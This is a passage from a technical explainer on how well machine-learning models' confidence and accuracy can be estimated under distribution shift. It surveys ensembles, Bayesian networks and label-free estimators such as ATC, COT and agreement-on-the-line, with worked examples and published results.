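Temperature scaling divides a network's raw scores by a constant chosen on held-out source data, so that its confidence matches its accuracy on that data. Dropout switches off random units at prediction time and averages the results. Ensembles were the best overall, and an ensemble of five networks gave most of the benefit. But calibration got worse for every method as the shift grew. Ensembles had no advantage in calibration on a dataset of advertisement clicks, where Ovadia and colleagues replaced some categories with random ones. The ensembles' median calibration error was 10.0 points,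 against 9.7 for a single network.

Artificial corruptions might be unrepresentative, so *Beyond Deep Ensembles* (Seligmann, Becker and colleagues, 2023) used shifts from real applications, such as wildlife cameras in new places and satellite images from later years. For image networks, ensembles were again more accurate and usually less overconfident. Where a single model was already well calibrated, however, an ensemble tended to be underconfident, because averaging lowers confidence whether or not it was too high.

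Ensembles brought almost no benefit when Seligmann and colleagues adapted a pretrained language model to judge comments and product reviews. They suspect that the networks all reached nearly the same solution because they started from the same pretrained weights. This limitation matters more now that most models are built from pretrained ones.

### What newer models changed

Foundation models, which are trained on broad data before being adapted to a task, have improved calibration but not solved the problem. *Beyond Overconfidence* (2025) finds that adjusting their confidence using held-out source data works well for mild corruptions but can worsen calibration under severe shift. In a large comparison of image classifiers, *Where are we with calibration under dataset shift in image classification?* (2025) finds that the most robust results come from adapting several networks from foundation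 models, temperature-scaling each one and averaging them.

*Beyond Accuracy* (2026) tested geospatial foundation models on images with increasing cloud cover. Under heavy cloud, one model had a calibration error of 40 points, and temperature scaling did not reduce it. Ensembles helped somewhat. Replacing the final layer with a Gaussian process roughly halved the overconfidence at similar accuracy, but no method restored good calibration.

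Some results favour Bayesian training of language models. *Bayesian-LoRA* (2026) learns a distribution over the small set of weights that developers add when adapting a large model. It had the best calibration on three of four larger shifts, to exam questions in computer science, law and health. On the source data and small shifts, a Bayesian approximation that takes less compute and is applied after ordinary training was better calibrated.

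### Estimating the error rate or sorting the inputs

A model's confidence can rank its answers well and still give a poor estimate of its error rate. For example, a model that is 99% confident in each right answer and 95% confident in each wrong one ranks every right answer above every wrong one. But if half of its answers are wrong, its average confidence is 97% and its accuracy is 50%.

Similarly, the Bayesian neural network that Izmailov, Vikram and colleagues sampled lost the most accuracy on corrupted images but was slightly better than an ensemble at detecting that images came from other datasets. On photographs of house numbers, it scored 0.881 and the ensemble scored 0.853, on a scale where guessing scores 0.5 and perfect detection scores 1. A specialised detector scored 0.991.

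The same contrast appears with little training data. Raina and Schmah's *Out-of-Distribution Detection from Small Training Sets using Bayesian Neural Network Classifiers* (2025) found that, with at most 5,000 training examples, Bayesian scores were better at flagging unfamiliar images than the corresponding non-Bayesian scores. But with 50 training digits, Izmailov, Nicholson and colleagues' Bayesian network classified 53.4% of ordinary test digits correctly, compared with 66.4% for a single network.

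Sorting answers by uncertainty is useful when a person can take over the doubtful cases. In *Calibrated Sampling-Free Uncertainty Estimation in Bayesian Deep Learning*, Wieczorek, de Andrade and colleagues (2026) measure the share of questions a model can answer if at most 0.5% of its answers may be wrong. On a test of reasoning about images, this share was 14.6% with their method, compared with 8.2% for earlier methods of its kind. They also note that Bayesian training of large networks now takes about as much computation as ordinary training.

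The user still has to choose a confidence level below which the model should not answer, and a level chosen on source data may let through many more mistakes on target data. Ovadia and colleagues trained classifiers on DNA from ten classes of bacteria, then tested them on a mix of those classes and unfamiliar ones. Even with the best method, an ensemble, fewer than 65% of the predictions made with at least 90% confidence were right.

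Under mild shifts, an ensemble's average confidence can be a usable estimate of its accuracy, often within a few percentage points. Under severe shifts, it can be wrong by 10 points or far more, and it is usually too high. The confidence alone does not show which case applies. Another way to estimate accuracy, without using stated confidence, is to compare the separate answers of several networks.

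### Is the principle at fault?

Defenders of Bayesian deep learning can reply that none of these experiments tests the principle. Bayes' rule guarantees a correct forecast only when the prior and likelihood are sound and inference is exact, and the experiments meet none of these three conditions.

The easiest explanation is inaccurate inference, since even Hamiltonian Monte Carlo may not have reached the true posterior. *Do Bayesian Neural Networks Need To Be Fully Stochastic?* (2022) re-examined the samples from Izmailov, Vikram and colleagues and found that separate runs differed in accuracy by up to 8% on some corruptions, although they should agree if each had fully explored the same posterior.

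The dispute over "cold" posteriors also suggests that inference is part of the problem. Many researchers had found that networks predict better if they raise the posterior to a power above 1, which concentrates it on the best-fitting weights. This should not help if the model is right. Izmailov, Vikram and colleagues saw almost no such effect when they used accurate inference and no data augmentation, the practice of training on altered copies of the images. Cheng and colleagues found a strong effect with mean-field methods, also without augmentation. Changing the approximation mattered much more than switching between four simple families of priors. However, their tests involved no distribution shift.

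The failure on corrupted images, though, came from the prior, which gave too much probability to networks that react strongly to inputs absent from the training data. Poor approximation cannot explain it, because cruder methods did better than Hamiltonian Monte Carlo and the argument about black pixels holds for the exact posterior. The model family was not too narrow either, since it contained the conventionally trained network, which performed much better on these images.

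This supports the defenders, because a prior can be changed. In *Quantifying Uncertainty in the Presence of Distribution Shifts*, Slavutsky and Blei (2025) let the prior depend on the unlabelled target inputs as well as the training data, so that uncertainty rises for inputs far from the source. They prepare the method with small samples of the training data that imitate possible shifts, and report much better uncertainty estimates on synthetic and real data.

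But we cannot learn from source data which prior is right for directions in which the data do not vary. Suppose a linear model has an input that is always 0 in the source and 1 in the target. A prior variance of 1 for its coefficient adds 1 to the squared error we forecast, while a prior like EmpCov, with a variance of 0.0001, adds almost nothing. Both fit the source equally well. The smaller forecast is right if the true coefficient is 0, but if it is 2, the input adds 4 to the actual squared error, and the kind of prior that made networks robust to noise gives the worse forecast.

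## Can a model's outputs on unlabelled data reveal its accuracy?

Methods that use a classifier's outputs on unlabelled target data can often estimate its accuracy to within a few percentage points. Each method assumes that some relationship between outputs and mistakes stays the same when the data change. The target error is not identifiable without an assumption about the shift, so every method must fail on some shifts.

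### Counting doubtful answers

An overconfident model's average confidence overstates its accuracy. Garg and colleagues' estimator, Average Thresholded Confidence (ATC), uses confidence only to sort the inputs. It needs labelled source examples that the model did not train on.

1. Measure the model's error on these source examples.
2. Give each example a score, such as the model's highest class probability.
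3. Choose the threshold t so that the share of source examples scoring below t equals the source error.
4. Predict that the target error is the share of target inputs scoring below t.

Suppose the model errs on 10% of source examples. If 10% of source examples have confidence below 0.82, the threshold is 0.82. If 27% of target inputs fall below that threshold, the predicted error is 27%. A more overconfident model that ranked the inputs by confidence in the same order would have a higher threshold but the same predicted error.

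The inputs below the threshold need not be the ones the model gets wrong. Some doubtful answers are right and some confident ones are wrong, so

predicted error − true error = (share of answers that are right but below t) − (share that are wrong but above t).

We chose t to make these two shares equal on the source. ATC relies on the implicit assumption that they stay equal on the target.

Confident mistakes on one subgroup break this balance. Suppose 270 of 1,000 target inputs fall below the threshold, and 200 of the others show a dog breed that was missing from training. If the model confidently gets all 200 right and the balance holds, its error is 27%. If it gets all 200 wrong with the same confidence, its error is 47%, but ATC still predicts 27%.

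Garg and colleagues proved that the balance can still hold when a spurious correlation changes. In a numerical version of their example, the sign of one feature always matches the label, and its size is spread evenly between 0.1 and 1.1. A second feature is either 0.5 or −0.5, and its sign matches the label in 90% of source examples. The classifier predicts the sign of the two features' sum, and its confidence increases with the size of the sum.

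When the features agree, the size of the sum is at least 0.6 and the classifier is right. When they disagree, the classifier is wrong if the first feature is smaller than 0.5, which happens 40% of the time. The size of the sum is below 0.2 in 40% of disagreements too, when the first feature is between 0.3 and 0.7. The right threshold is therefore 0.2, however often the features disagree. If disagreement rises from 10% to 70%, the true error and ATC's prediction both rise from 4% to 28%.

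The result depends on the first feature keeping its distribution. If its size varies only between 0.1 and 0.6 on the target, the classifier is wrong on 80% of the disagreeing examples, but only 60% of the disagreeing examples fall below the threshold. With 70% disagreement, the true error is 56%, but ATC predicts 42%.

Garg and colleagues tested ATC on image and text classifiers and reported estimation errors two to four times smaller than those of earlier methods. On some datasets, the advantage fell outside that range. On natural variants of ImageNet, ATC was off by 0.8 percentage points on average and the best earlier method by 5.8. On microscope images of cells, the figures were 4.5 and 4.8. On one dataset of objects with subpopulations missing from training, they were 18.3 and 29.3.

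### Comparing predicted labels with expected ones

The mix of labels a model predicts can expose mistakes even when the model is confident. If ten classes are equally common and the model calls 40% of the images frogs, at least 30% of its answers must be wrong. *Characterizing Out-of-Distribution Error via Optimal Transport* (Lu, Qin et al., 2023) calls this gap between predicted and true label frequencies "pseudo-label shift" and reports that, on corrupted images, average confidence was most misleading where the gap was large.

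Confidence Optimal Transport (COT) assumes that each label is as common in the target data as in the source data. It takes as many labels as there are target inputs, in the source's proportions, and matches them one-to-one with the inputs so that the average probability the model gave to the matched labels is as high as possible. The estimated error is 1 minus that average.

Suppose two labels are equally common and the model is 90% confident in label 1 for every target input. Average confidence implies an error of 10%. COT has to pair half the inputs with label 2, at a transport cost of 0.9 each, so its estimate is 0.5 × 0.1 + 0.5 × 0.9 = 50%. This is the true error if the labels are still equally common in the target data. COT's estimate is never lower than average confidence's, because requiring the labels to appear in fixed proportions cannot lower the transport cost.

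A variant called COTT adds a threshold, chosen on source data as in ATC, and estimates the error as the share of pairs whose cost is above it. The table shows the average gap, in percentage points, between estimated and true error in Lu and colleagues' tests.

| Target data | Average confidence | ATC | COT | COTT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-100, corrupted images | 10.8 | 6.6 | 2.1 | 2.6 |
| ImageNet, natural variants | 8.5 | 2.6 | 3.9 | 2.4 |
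| Objects, new subpopulations | 31.4 | 16.6 | 17.8 | 10.5 |
| Online comments | 1.5 | 2.3 | 1.2 | 4.7 |

ATC predicted an error of around 10% on some target sets with new subpopulations, where the true error was close to 100%. COTT did worst on the online comments, where it overestimated the error and where label frequencies differ between source and target.

COT assumes the opposite of label shift. When Lipton and colleagues' pneumonia classifier flagged 5% of patients instead of the usual 0.1%, label shift implied that 8.3% were ill. Under COT's assumption, pneumonia is as rare as before, so nearly all the extra flags are false alarms. The classifier's outputs are the same in both cases, so choosing between the two methods requires outside knowledge, such as whether there is an epidemic.

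COT also misses confident mistakes that cancel out in the class totals. For example, if a model labels ten cats as dogs and ten dogs as cats, its predicted class frequencies are still correct.

### Retraining on the model's own predictions

Some changes in the inputs do not affect a model's outputs. Suppose a linear model has two inputs, and the second was always 0 in the source data. If training starts with both coefficients at 0, the second stays at 0. If the first ends at 1, the model predicts 1 for any target input (1, s), although the true answer may depend on s.

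Yu, Yang and colleagues (2022), in *Predicting Out-of-Distribution Error with the Projection Norm*, look for such changes in the weights instead. They label the target inputs with the model's own predictions, then train a new network on these labels, starting from the same pretrained weights as the original. They measure the distance between the new network's weights and those of a reference network, trained the same way on an equal number of labelled source examples. A larger distance suggests a higher target error.

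In the linear example, retraining on the input (1, s) with the label 1 gives the coefficients 1/(1 + s²) and s/(1 + s²). For s ≥ 0, their distance from the original coefficients is s/√(1 + s²), which is 0 when s = 0 and 0.71 when s = 1. If the true second coefficient is c, the model's prediction is off by c·s. The distance depends on s but not on c, so it can show that the input has moved in an unfamiliar direction, but not whether moving in that direction affects the true label.

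Yu and colleagues assume covariate shift to link the distance to the error. They also assume that source and target share their main directions of variation, and that the target inputs capture as much of the true function as the source inputs do. In a linear approximation of one network, the amounts captured by the source and target inputs were within a factor of two of each other on most corrupted versions of CIFAR-10.

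Projection Norm ranked corrupted image datasets almost perfectly, with average rank correlations of 0.991 on CIFAR-10 and 0.992 on CIFAR-100. ATC was close behind, at 0.989 and 0.980. The two methods differed more on the hardest datasets, where ATC often underestimated the error and Projection Norm still did well at error rates of 90%. On a task of judging whether one sentence implies another, Projection Norm's average rank correlation was only 0.727, slightly below the 0.734 of a simple entropy score.

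Projection Norm is a distance between weights, so converting it into an error rate requires labelled data from other shifts. Projection Norm also needs at least about 1,000 target inputs. With 100 images from each CIFAR-100 target, the share of variation in error that it explained (R²) fell from above 0.9 to 0.47. Under label shift it typically overestimates error, because it responds to any difference between the distributions, including those that make the task easier.

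Yu and colleagues also tried images altered to fool the network. At the strongest setting, the true error was 100%. Projection Norm predicted 28%, and the other methods, converted to error rates in the same way, predicted below 0%.

### Stability under small changes

If rotating a photograph slightly changes a model's answer, the answer was probably unreliable. Ng, Hulkund and colleagues (2022) turn this idea into a score in *Predicting Out-of-Domain Generalization with Neighborhood Invariance*. They make ten altered copies of each target input and run the model on all eleven versions. The input's score is the share of versions that receive the most common label, and the model's score is the average over all target inputs. If the model labels nine of the eleven versions of a picture "cat", that picture scores 0.82.

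Ng and colleagues evaluated stability on more than 4,600 models and over 100 pairs of source and target, using Kendall's τ, which is the share of model pairs a score ranks correctly minus the share it ranks incorrectly. On variants of CIFAR-10, stability reached 0.77 and ATC 0.55. On ordinary variants of ImageNet the two were nearly equal, at 0.72 and 0.70. On ImageNet-A, photographs chosen because classifiers fail on them, they reached 0.59 and 0.25. Although stability ranked models well on ImageNet-A, its accuracy estimates there were off by about 31 points when Ng and colleagues derived them from a line fitted to other models' results.

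The method assumes covariate shift and alterations that preserve the label. Random combinations of image changes worked well on digits, with a τ of 0.64, but flipping and cropping gave a τ of −0.32, since a flipped or cropped digit may no longer be a digit.

The target also has to be fairly close to the source for these measures to work. A model that gives the same answer to every input is perfectly stable, however often it is wrong. Ng and colleagues showed how the measures fail with distance, using artificial data on a sphere in 16 dimensions. Both stability and ATC ranked models well near the source, lost all correlation with accuracy about 45 degrees away, and ranked models in roughly the reverse order on the far side.

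Measuring stability takes extra computation, so it is worthwhile only if it adds information beyond the model's confidence. Kalita and Singh (2026) derive a condition for this in *When Does Perturbation Consistency Add Information Beyond Softmax Confidence?* A classifier computes a raw score for each class and picks the class with the highest score. A small change can flip the answer only if it moves the raw scores by a distance of at least the margin (the gap between the top two scores) divided by √2. If the top scores are 5 and 3, the distance must be at least 1.41.

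The original output already gives the margin, so stability adds information only if right and wrong answers with the same original scores move by different amounts when the input changes. On ordinary test images they hardly did, and among answers with similar margins, the size of the movement separated right from wrong with a score of 0.515, where guessing scores 0.5. In every model family tested, a combined measure of stable labels and stable confidence was worse at finding mistakes than confidence alone.

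The exceptions were inputs that made confidence misleading. On images with added noise, stability was better than the margin at detecting mistakes. It was also better than confidence at separating ordinary images from images altered to fool the model, with a score of 0.83 versus 0.37. The gain under noise did not carry over to other kinds of shift. These tests concern mistakes on single images, so they do not directly contradict Ng and colleagues' results for whole datasets, where errors can cancel.

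Kalita and Singh also found models that were stable but often wrong. On retinal scans, four image networks had accuracies of 62% to 65%, but their combined stability scores were between 0.93 and 0.95, where 1 means that nothing changed. The gap between stability and accuracy arose partly because the frequency of each disease had changed. Correcting for that change closed about 40% of the gap.

### A second model as reference

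A model's own outputs may not reveal a mistake that it makes confidently and consistently, but a second model with different training might disagree. *Bridging Domain Expertise and Generalization for Performance Estimation* uses a foundation model as the second model, in a method called FRAP. The usual choice is CLIP, which compares an image with a text description of each class.

CLIP's raw probabilities are almost equal across classes, so FRAP first rescales them to resemble the tested model's as closely as possible. It then averages the two models' probabilities for each input, giving more weight to the more confident model. The input's score is the sum, over classes, of the tested model's probability times the averaged probability. As in ATC, FRAP uses a threshold chosen on source data to turn these scores into an error estimate.

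Suppose the tested model gives "cat" a probability of 0.9 and "dog" 0.1. The score is 0.78 if CLIP gives "cat" 0.8, but 0.56 if CLIP gives "dog" 0.8. If the threshold lies between these scores, FRAP would count the input as a probable mistake only when CLIP disagrees, even though the tested model is equally confident in both cases.

Across 18 sets of shifts, FRAP's estimates were off by 6.5 points on average, compared with 6.7 for COTT and about 8.5 for ATC. FRAP was the most accurate method on six of the 18. On natural variants of CIFAR-10, it was off by 2.1 points on average, compared with 12.0 for COTT. But on handwritten digits it was off by 12.4 points, while a simpler method based on the change in average confidence was off by 2.0.

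Most of the improvement over ATC depends on CLIP. When random probabilities replaced CLIP's, the average gap rose to 8.1 points, only slightly smaller than ATC's. The benefit of rescaling is less clear. With another foundation model, SigLIP, rescaling gave an average gap of 7.3 points, while SigLIP's own fixed scale gave 5.7, the lowest average of all.

FRAP implicitly assumes that the reference model does not share the tested model's mistakes on the target data. This is a weaker form of the independence assumption that made it possible to estimate three classifiers' error rates without labels. If both models mistake a husky for a wolf, their agreement makes the wrong answer look more reliable.

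The reference can also predict mistakes directly. In *Can We Reliably Rank Model Performance across Domains without Labeled Data?*, Rammouz, Gonzalez and colleagues (2025) showed language models examples of a classifier's right and wrong answers from one domain, then asked them to judge whether the classifier would be right on texts from other domains. They estimated the classifier's accuracy in each domain as the share of texts it was predicted to get right, and used these estimates only to rank the domains.

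In one test, classifiers had to recognise offensive language in a collection of over 14,000 tweets from 15 American cities. The two best language models, Gemma-3-12B and LLaMa-3.1-8B, reached average rank correlations of 0.635 and 0.625 with the true order. A smaller language model trained specifically to predict mistakes reached 0.419. On Amazon reviews from 15 product categories, LLaMa's correlation fell to 0.392 and Gemma's to −0.015.

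Rammouz and colleagues concluded that rankings are reliable under two conditions:

- The true accuracies differ substantially between domains. The standard deviation was 2.8 percentage points across the cities but only 1.5 across the product categories, so small estimation errors could reorder the categories.
- The predicted mistakes match the classifier's actual mistakes.

They tested both conditions by adding artificial errors to the classifiers' answers. As the accuracy gap between domains widened, the rank correlation rose from about 0.2 to 0.8. Rankings were more stable when the added errors fell on texts where the language model had predicted a mistake.

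Neither condition is easy to check without target labels. The first also limits how well any method can appear to perform. With about 930 tweets per city and an accuracy near 81%, chance alone moves each measured accuracy by about 1.3 points, so the order of the cities that methods are judged against is partly noise.

### Ranking models before any target data exist

A hospital may have to choose between models before it has any images from the place where it will use them. Mahbub and Biswas (2026), in *STAMP*, propose a score that needs only source images. It compares a model's outputs on pairs of chest X-rays from the same patient with its outputs on pairs from different patients:

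STAMP = 1 − (average squared difference for the same patient)/(average squared difference for different patients).

If the two averages are 0.05 and 0.20, the score is 0.75. A high score means the outputs depend mostly on the patient, and little on things that vary between visits, such as the patient's position or the machine's settings. The pairs include patients whose recorded diagnosis changed between visits, so a model that correctly detects the change gets a lower score. Even so, the score ranked models better with these pairs than with pairs that had identical diagnoses, possibly because the recorded diagnoses contain many mistakes.

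Mahbub and Biswas scored 44 models on X-rays from one American collection, then compared the scores with the models' AUROC on four other collections. AUROC is the chance that a model ranks a random image with a finding above a random image without it. The table gives the rank correlation between the scores and AUROC on each target collection.

| Target dataset | STAMP | AUROC on source data | ATC |
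|---|---|---|---|
| VinDr-CXR | 0.855 | 0.861 | 0.448 |
| CheXpert | 0.851 | 0.869 | 0.442 |
| MIMIC-CXR | 0.844 | 0.887 | 0.402 |
| RSNA Pneumonia | 0.311 | 0.291 | 0.229 |

ATC did poorly even though it used unlabelled target images, but it is designed to estimate one model's error rate, which is not what AUROC measures. STAMP failed on the fourth dataset, which tests only for pneumonia, while the STAMP score covers 14 findings. Restricting the score to the pneumonia output raised the correlation to 0.663, but knowing to do this requires some knowledge of the target task.

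The theory behind STAMP assumes limited covariate shift and a model whose outputs change smoothly with the input. It also assumes that models whose outputs vary more within a class make more mistakes on the target. In practice, the variation between source pairs has to resemble the variation the shift will cause. For example, pairs from repeat visits to one hospital system may reveal little about the effect of a scanner the system has never used.

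STAMP uses no target data, so it gives the same ranking for every target. If one model is better in Vietnam and another is better in Boston, the ranking must be wrong for one of the two places. The ranking also can't show how large the error will be in either.

Developers can already rank models by their AUROC on held-out source data. On average, source AUROC had a correlation of 0.727 with target performance, slightly higher than STAMP's 0.715. STAMP does add some information, since its correlation with target performance was still 0.536 after Mahbub and Biswas controlled for source AUROC and model size.

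## When does accuracy on old data predict accuracy on new data?

Among models trained on the same data, those with higher source accuracy usually have higher target accuracy, and on many benchmarks source accuracy predicts target accuracy almost exactly. The chest X-ray models broadly fit this pattern. The relationship can disappear or reverse when models gain source accuracy from features that cause errors on the target.

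### A straight line after the probit transform

*Accuracy on the Line* (Miller, Taori and colleagues, 2021) compared source and target accuracy across more than 3,000 trained models, from nearest-neighbour methods and kernel machines to large neural networks. The shifts included newly collected versions of standard image datasets, artificial fog, satellite images from later years and photos from wildlife cameras in new places.

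They plotted the accuracies after a probit transform, Φ⁻¹, where Φ(z) is the probability that a standard normal variable is below z. The transform turns 50% into 0, 84% into about 1 and 97.7% into about 2, so it stretches the scale near 0% and 100%. On this scale, most of the models lay close to a straight line:

Φ⁻¹(target accuracy) = a·Φ⁻¹(source accuracy) + b.

Suppose the slope a is 0.9 and the intercept b is −0.4. A source accuracy of 95% has a probit of 1.645, and 0.9 × 1.645 − 0.4 = 1.08, which corresponds to a target accuracy of 86%. A model with 90% source accuracy would reach 77%, so a five-point difference in source accuracy corresponds to a difference of about nine points in target accuracy.

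The line explained 99.5% of the variation among 1,060 models on CIFAR-10.1, a new test set collected the same way as CIFAR-10's, and 98.4% among 162 models on the satellite images. Changing a model's size, training it for longer or giving it more source data only moved it along the line. Kernel machines and deep networks trained on CIFAR-10 fell on the same line, so a more flexible family did not have its own relationship between source and target accuracy.

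If the slope is positive, models with higher source accuracy should also have higher target accuracy, so we can rank models by their source accuracy. The ranking is less certain for models with nearly equal source accuracy, because a line that fits a wide range of models well can still put similar models in the wrong order. To predict a model's target accuracy, we also need the values of a and b, which differ from shift to shift. Fitting them directly requires the target accuracies of several models, which we need target labels to measure.

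### Disagreement between two training runs

We can measure how often two classifiers disagree on unlabelled data. Two classifiers that each have an error rate of ε can disagree on anywhere from none of the inputs, when they make identical mistakes, to a fraction 2ε, when they never err on the same input. In *Assessing Generalization of SGD via Disagreement*, Jiang, Nagarajan and colleagues (2021) found that for neural networks the disagreement rate is usually close to ε. They trained pairs of networks with the same design on the same data, changing only the random starting weights. With 10,000 training images from CIFAR-10, the average error was 33.7% and the average disagreement was 30.7%. Nakkiran and Bansal had earlier found a similar match between disagreement and error for networks trained on separate data, but that method needs a second labelled training set.

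Jiang and colleagues proved that if the ensemble of all possible training runs is calibrated, the average error of a run equals the average rate at which two runs disagree. Suppose there are two labels, and consider the inputs on which 70% of runs predict label 1. Two random runs disagree on such an input with probability 2 × 0.7 × 0.3 = 42%. If the ensemble is calibrated, 70% of these inputs have label 1, so a random run is wrong with probability 0.7 × 0.3 + 0.3 × 0.7, which is also 42%. The same holds at every other level of confidence.

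If only 40% of those inputs have label 1 on the target, the error rises to 0.4 × 0.3 + 0.6 × 0.7 = 54%, but disagreement stays at 42%. Checking whether the ensemble is still calibrated requires target labels, which could be used to measure the error directly. *A Note on "Assessing Generalization of SGD via Disagreement"* (Kirsch and Gal, 2022) calls the approach circular for this reason. Kirsch and Gal tested 25 networks trained on CIFAR-10 and found that calibration worsened under shift and on inputs where the networks disagreed more.

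Error and disagreement still matched under some shifts. Jiang and colleagues trained networks on one of four image styles (photographs, paintings, cartoons and sketches) and tested them on the others. For pretrained networks, disagreement was roughly equal to error except when networks trained on photographs were tested on cartoons or sketches, and when networks trained on sketches were tested on photographs.

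### Agreement on the line

Baek, Jiang and colleagues (2022), in *Agreement-on-the-Line*, do not assume that disagreement equals error. They compare how often pairs of networks agree on the source with how often they agree on the target. Across hundreds of networks and more than 20 benchmarks, they observed three properties:

- When source and target accuracy lie close to a line on the probit scale, source and target agreement do too.
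- The two lines then have nearly the same slope and intercept.
- When the accuracies do not lie close to a line, neither do the agreements.

In each cell of the table, the first number is for the accuracy line and the second for the agreement line.

| Target data | Slopes | Intercepts | R² |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10.1 | 0.842 and 0.857 | −0.216 and −0.205 | 0.999 and 0.997 |
| CIFAR-10.2 | 0.768 and 0.839 | −0.287 and −0.226 | 0.999 and 0.996 |
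| CIFAR-10 with artificial snow | 0.762 and 0.766 | −0.289 and −0.266 | 0.974 and 0.974 |
| Satellite images (fMoW) | 0.952 and 0.954 | −0.163 and −0.121 | 0.998 and 0.995 |
| Tissue slides (Camelyon17) | 0.373 and 0.381 | 0.046 and 0.075 | 0.263 and 0.226 |
| Wildlife cameras (iWildCam) | 0.700 and 0.411 | −0.037 and −0.094 | 0.738 and 0.424 |

Both relationships are weak on the last two datasets. For wildlife cameras, this may be partly because the models do not all fall on one line. Miller and colleagues found that networks pretrained on ImageNet followed a different line from networks trained from scratch.

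The agreement line leads to a simple way of estimating target accuracy, called ALine-S:

1. Measure each network's accuracy on labelled source data.
2. Measure how often each pair of networks agrees on source inputs and on unlabelled target inputs.
3. Apply the probit transform to the agreement rates and fit a line to them.
4. Use that line to convert each network's source accuracy into a target accuracy.

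Suppose one pair of networks agrees on 80% of source inputs and 64% of target inputs, and another pair agrees on 95% and 86%. On probit-scaled axes, the line through these two points has a slope of 0.9 and an intercept of −0.4. If accuracy follows the same line, a network with 90% source accuracy should reach 77% on the target.

A second version, ALine-D, also uses the target agreement of each particular pair. If two networks agree more often on the target than the line predicts, ALine-D raises its estimates for both. Each pair gives one equation for the average of its two probit accuracies:

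average target accuracy = target agreement + a·(average source accuracy − source agreement),

where every quantity is on the probit scale. With at least three networks, least squares then gives an estimate for each one.

ALine-D's estimates were off by 0.3 to 2.1 percentage points on average on seven of the eight main datasets with a clear line, and by 3.9 points on CIFAR-10.2, where the agreement and accuracy lines differ more. For a network with 95% source accuracy on that dataset, the agreement line gives a target accuracy of 87.6% and the accuracy line gives 83.6%. Using raw agreement as the accuracy estimate gave errors of 2.6 to 9.0 points on the same eight datasets. On datasets without a clear line, ALine-D was off by 5.5 points for tissue slides and 5.0 points for wildlife cameras.

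The networks can be copies of a single network saved at different points in training. Baek and colleagues estimated the accuracies of such copies with average errors of 2.2 points on CIFAR-10.1 and 3.6 on ImageNetV2, a newly collected ImageNet test set.

Unlike other estimators, this method can be checked without target labels, because a poor fit between source and target agreement is a sign that the estimates may be wrong. A good fit does not prove them right, however. The match between the agreement and accuracy lines has been observed but not proven in general, and shared mistakes can mislead this method like any other based on agreement. The lines also do not match for every expressive model family. Baek and colleagues found that their slopes and intercepts differed for kernel machines, nearest neighbours and random forests.

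### Fine-tuned foundation models

Networks adapted from one foundation model may end up nearly alike and make the same mistakes, as the language models in Seligmann and colleagues' ensembles did. If the networks then agree as often on the target as on the source, the agreement line is the diagonal, and the agreement method predicts no loss of accuracy even when accuracy falls.

*Predicting the Performance of Foundation Models via Agreement-on-the-Line* (2024) tested three ways of making the networks differ: starting each from a different random head (the final layer, which turns features into answers), training each on the data in a different order, and training each on a different random tenth of the data. Only random heads reliably made the agreement line match the accuracy line. The other two left the agreement line too close to the diagonal.

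The table shows ALine-D's average error as a percentage of the true score. An error of 10% means estimating 45% or 55% when the true score is 50%.

| Source of variety | Corrupted CIFAR-10 | Questions on Amazon reviews | Questions on Reddit posts | Sentence pairs (SNLI) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random heads | 14.6% | 6.3% | 3.5% | 11.7% |
| Data order | 37.0% | 10.3% | 9.6% | 15.4% |
| Data subsets | 35.9% | 16.2% | 13.9% | 15.5% |

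The image results come from CLIP with only its head retrained, and the text results come from GPT-2 and OPT, which are small and old by today's standards. Language models pretrained on different text collections still fell on the same line after fine-tuning. Image models are less likely to do so, because earlier studies found that those pretrained on different image collections can have different target accuracy at the same source accuracy.

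More recent work also suggests that architecture and pretraining matter. In *Pretraining Shapes Spectral Structure*, Bae, Yoo and colleagues (2026) tried to rank 116 foundation models by robustness using only statistics of their weights. When they used one statistic for all the models, it ranked them weakly, because it rose with robustness in some groups of models and fell in others. When they chose a statistic for each group with the same architecture and pretraining strategy, it put 92% of model pairs within groups in the right order. That figure is probably optimistic, because they chose the statistics using the same models.

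### Why a line can appear

Miller and colleagues describe a simple model in which the line follows from a short calculation. The labels 1 and −1 are equally common. The inputs for each label follow a Gaussian distribution in d dimensions, centred at μ for label 1 and −μ for label −1, with standard deviation σ in every direction. A linear classifier predicts the sign of θ·x, where θ has length 1. Its source accuracy is Φ(θ·μ/σ), so the probit of that accuracy is θ·μ/σ.

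The shift moves the centre from μ to αμ + βΔ, where Δ is a random direction, and changes the standard deviation to γσ. The probit of the target accuracy becomes

(α/γ)·(θ·μ/σ) + β·(θ·Δ)/(γσ).

The first term is α/γ times the probit of the source accuracy, which gives a line with slope α/γ. The second term differs between classifiers, but in many dimensions a random direction is almost perpendicular to any fixed θ. With 100,000 dimensions, θ·Δ is typically about 0.003, so the classifiers lie very close to the line. Tripuraneni and colleagues use a different calculation to derive their linear relation for random-feature regression.

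The argument requires the classifiers to be independent of Δ. Someone who knows the models can choose a shift that lowers the accuracy of some much more than others. Pretraining data may also contain information about the shift, which can raise a pretrained model's accuracy on new data above the line.

The line can also disappear if the source inputs vary more in some directions than in others and the shift adds equal noise in every direction. Suppose one classifier uses a feature whose class averages are 1 and −1, with variance 1 within each class. Another uses a feature with averages of 0.1 and −0.1 and variance 0.01. Both have a source accuracy of Φ(1), or 84%. If the noise adds 1 to both variances, the first classifier's accuracy falls to 76% and the second's to 54%. If the noise instead doubles each variance, both fall to 76%.

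Miller and colleagues tested this prediction on CIFAR-10. The linear fit had an R² of 0.44 when the noise was equal in every direction and 0.93 when the noise had the same covariance as the images.

### Missing and reversed lines

On the Camelyon17 tissue slides, models with 95% source accuracy had target accuracies from about 50%, which is no better than chance, to 95%. The target slides came from a hospital that was not in the training data and whose staining and imaging were different. Source accuracy is therefore a poor predictor of target accuracy for these models.

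Teney, Oh and colleagues (2022) found in *ID and OOD Performance Are Sometimes Inversely Correlated on Real-world Datasets* that higher source accuracy can go with lower target accuracy on the same dataset. They retrained the last layer of each of ten pretrained networks for one to ten passes through the data, with ten random seeds. Almost every network had a range in which further gains in source accuracy came with losses in target accuracy. The pattern became clearer when they added a penalty that made the retrained layers rely on different features.

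Teney and colleagues argue that earlier studies missed inverse correlations between source and target accuracy because of the models they compared. When they kept only the layers trained for ten passes and pooled all ten networks, the falling trends disappeared, leaving a vertical band of models with similar source accuracy and very different target accuracy. They also found inverse correlations, to varying degrees, on four of five other datasets. In such cases, selecting the model with the highest source accuracy would miss the one that works best on the target.

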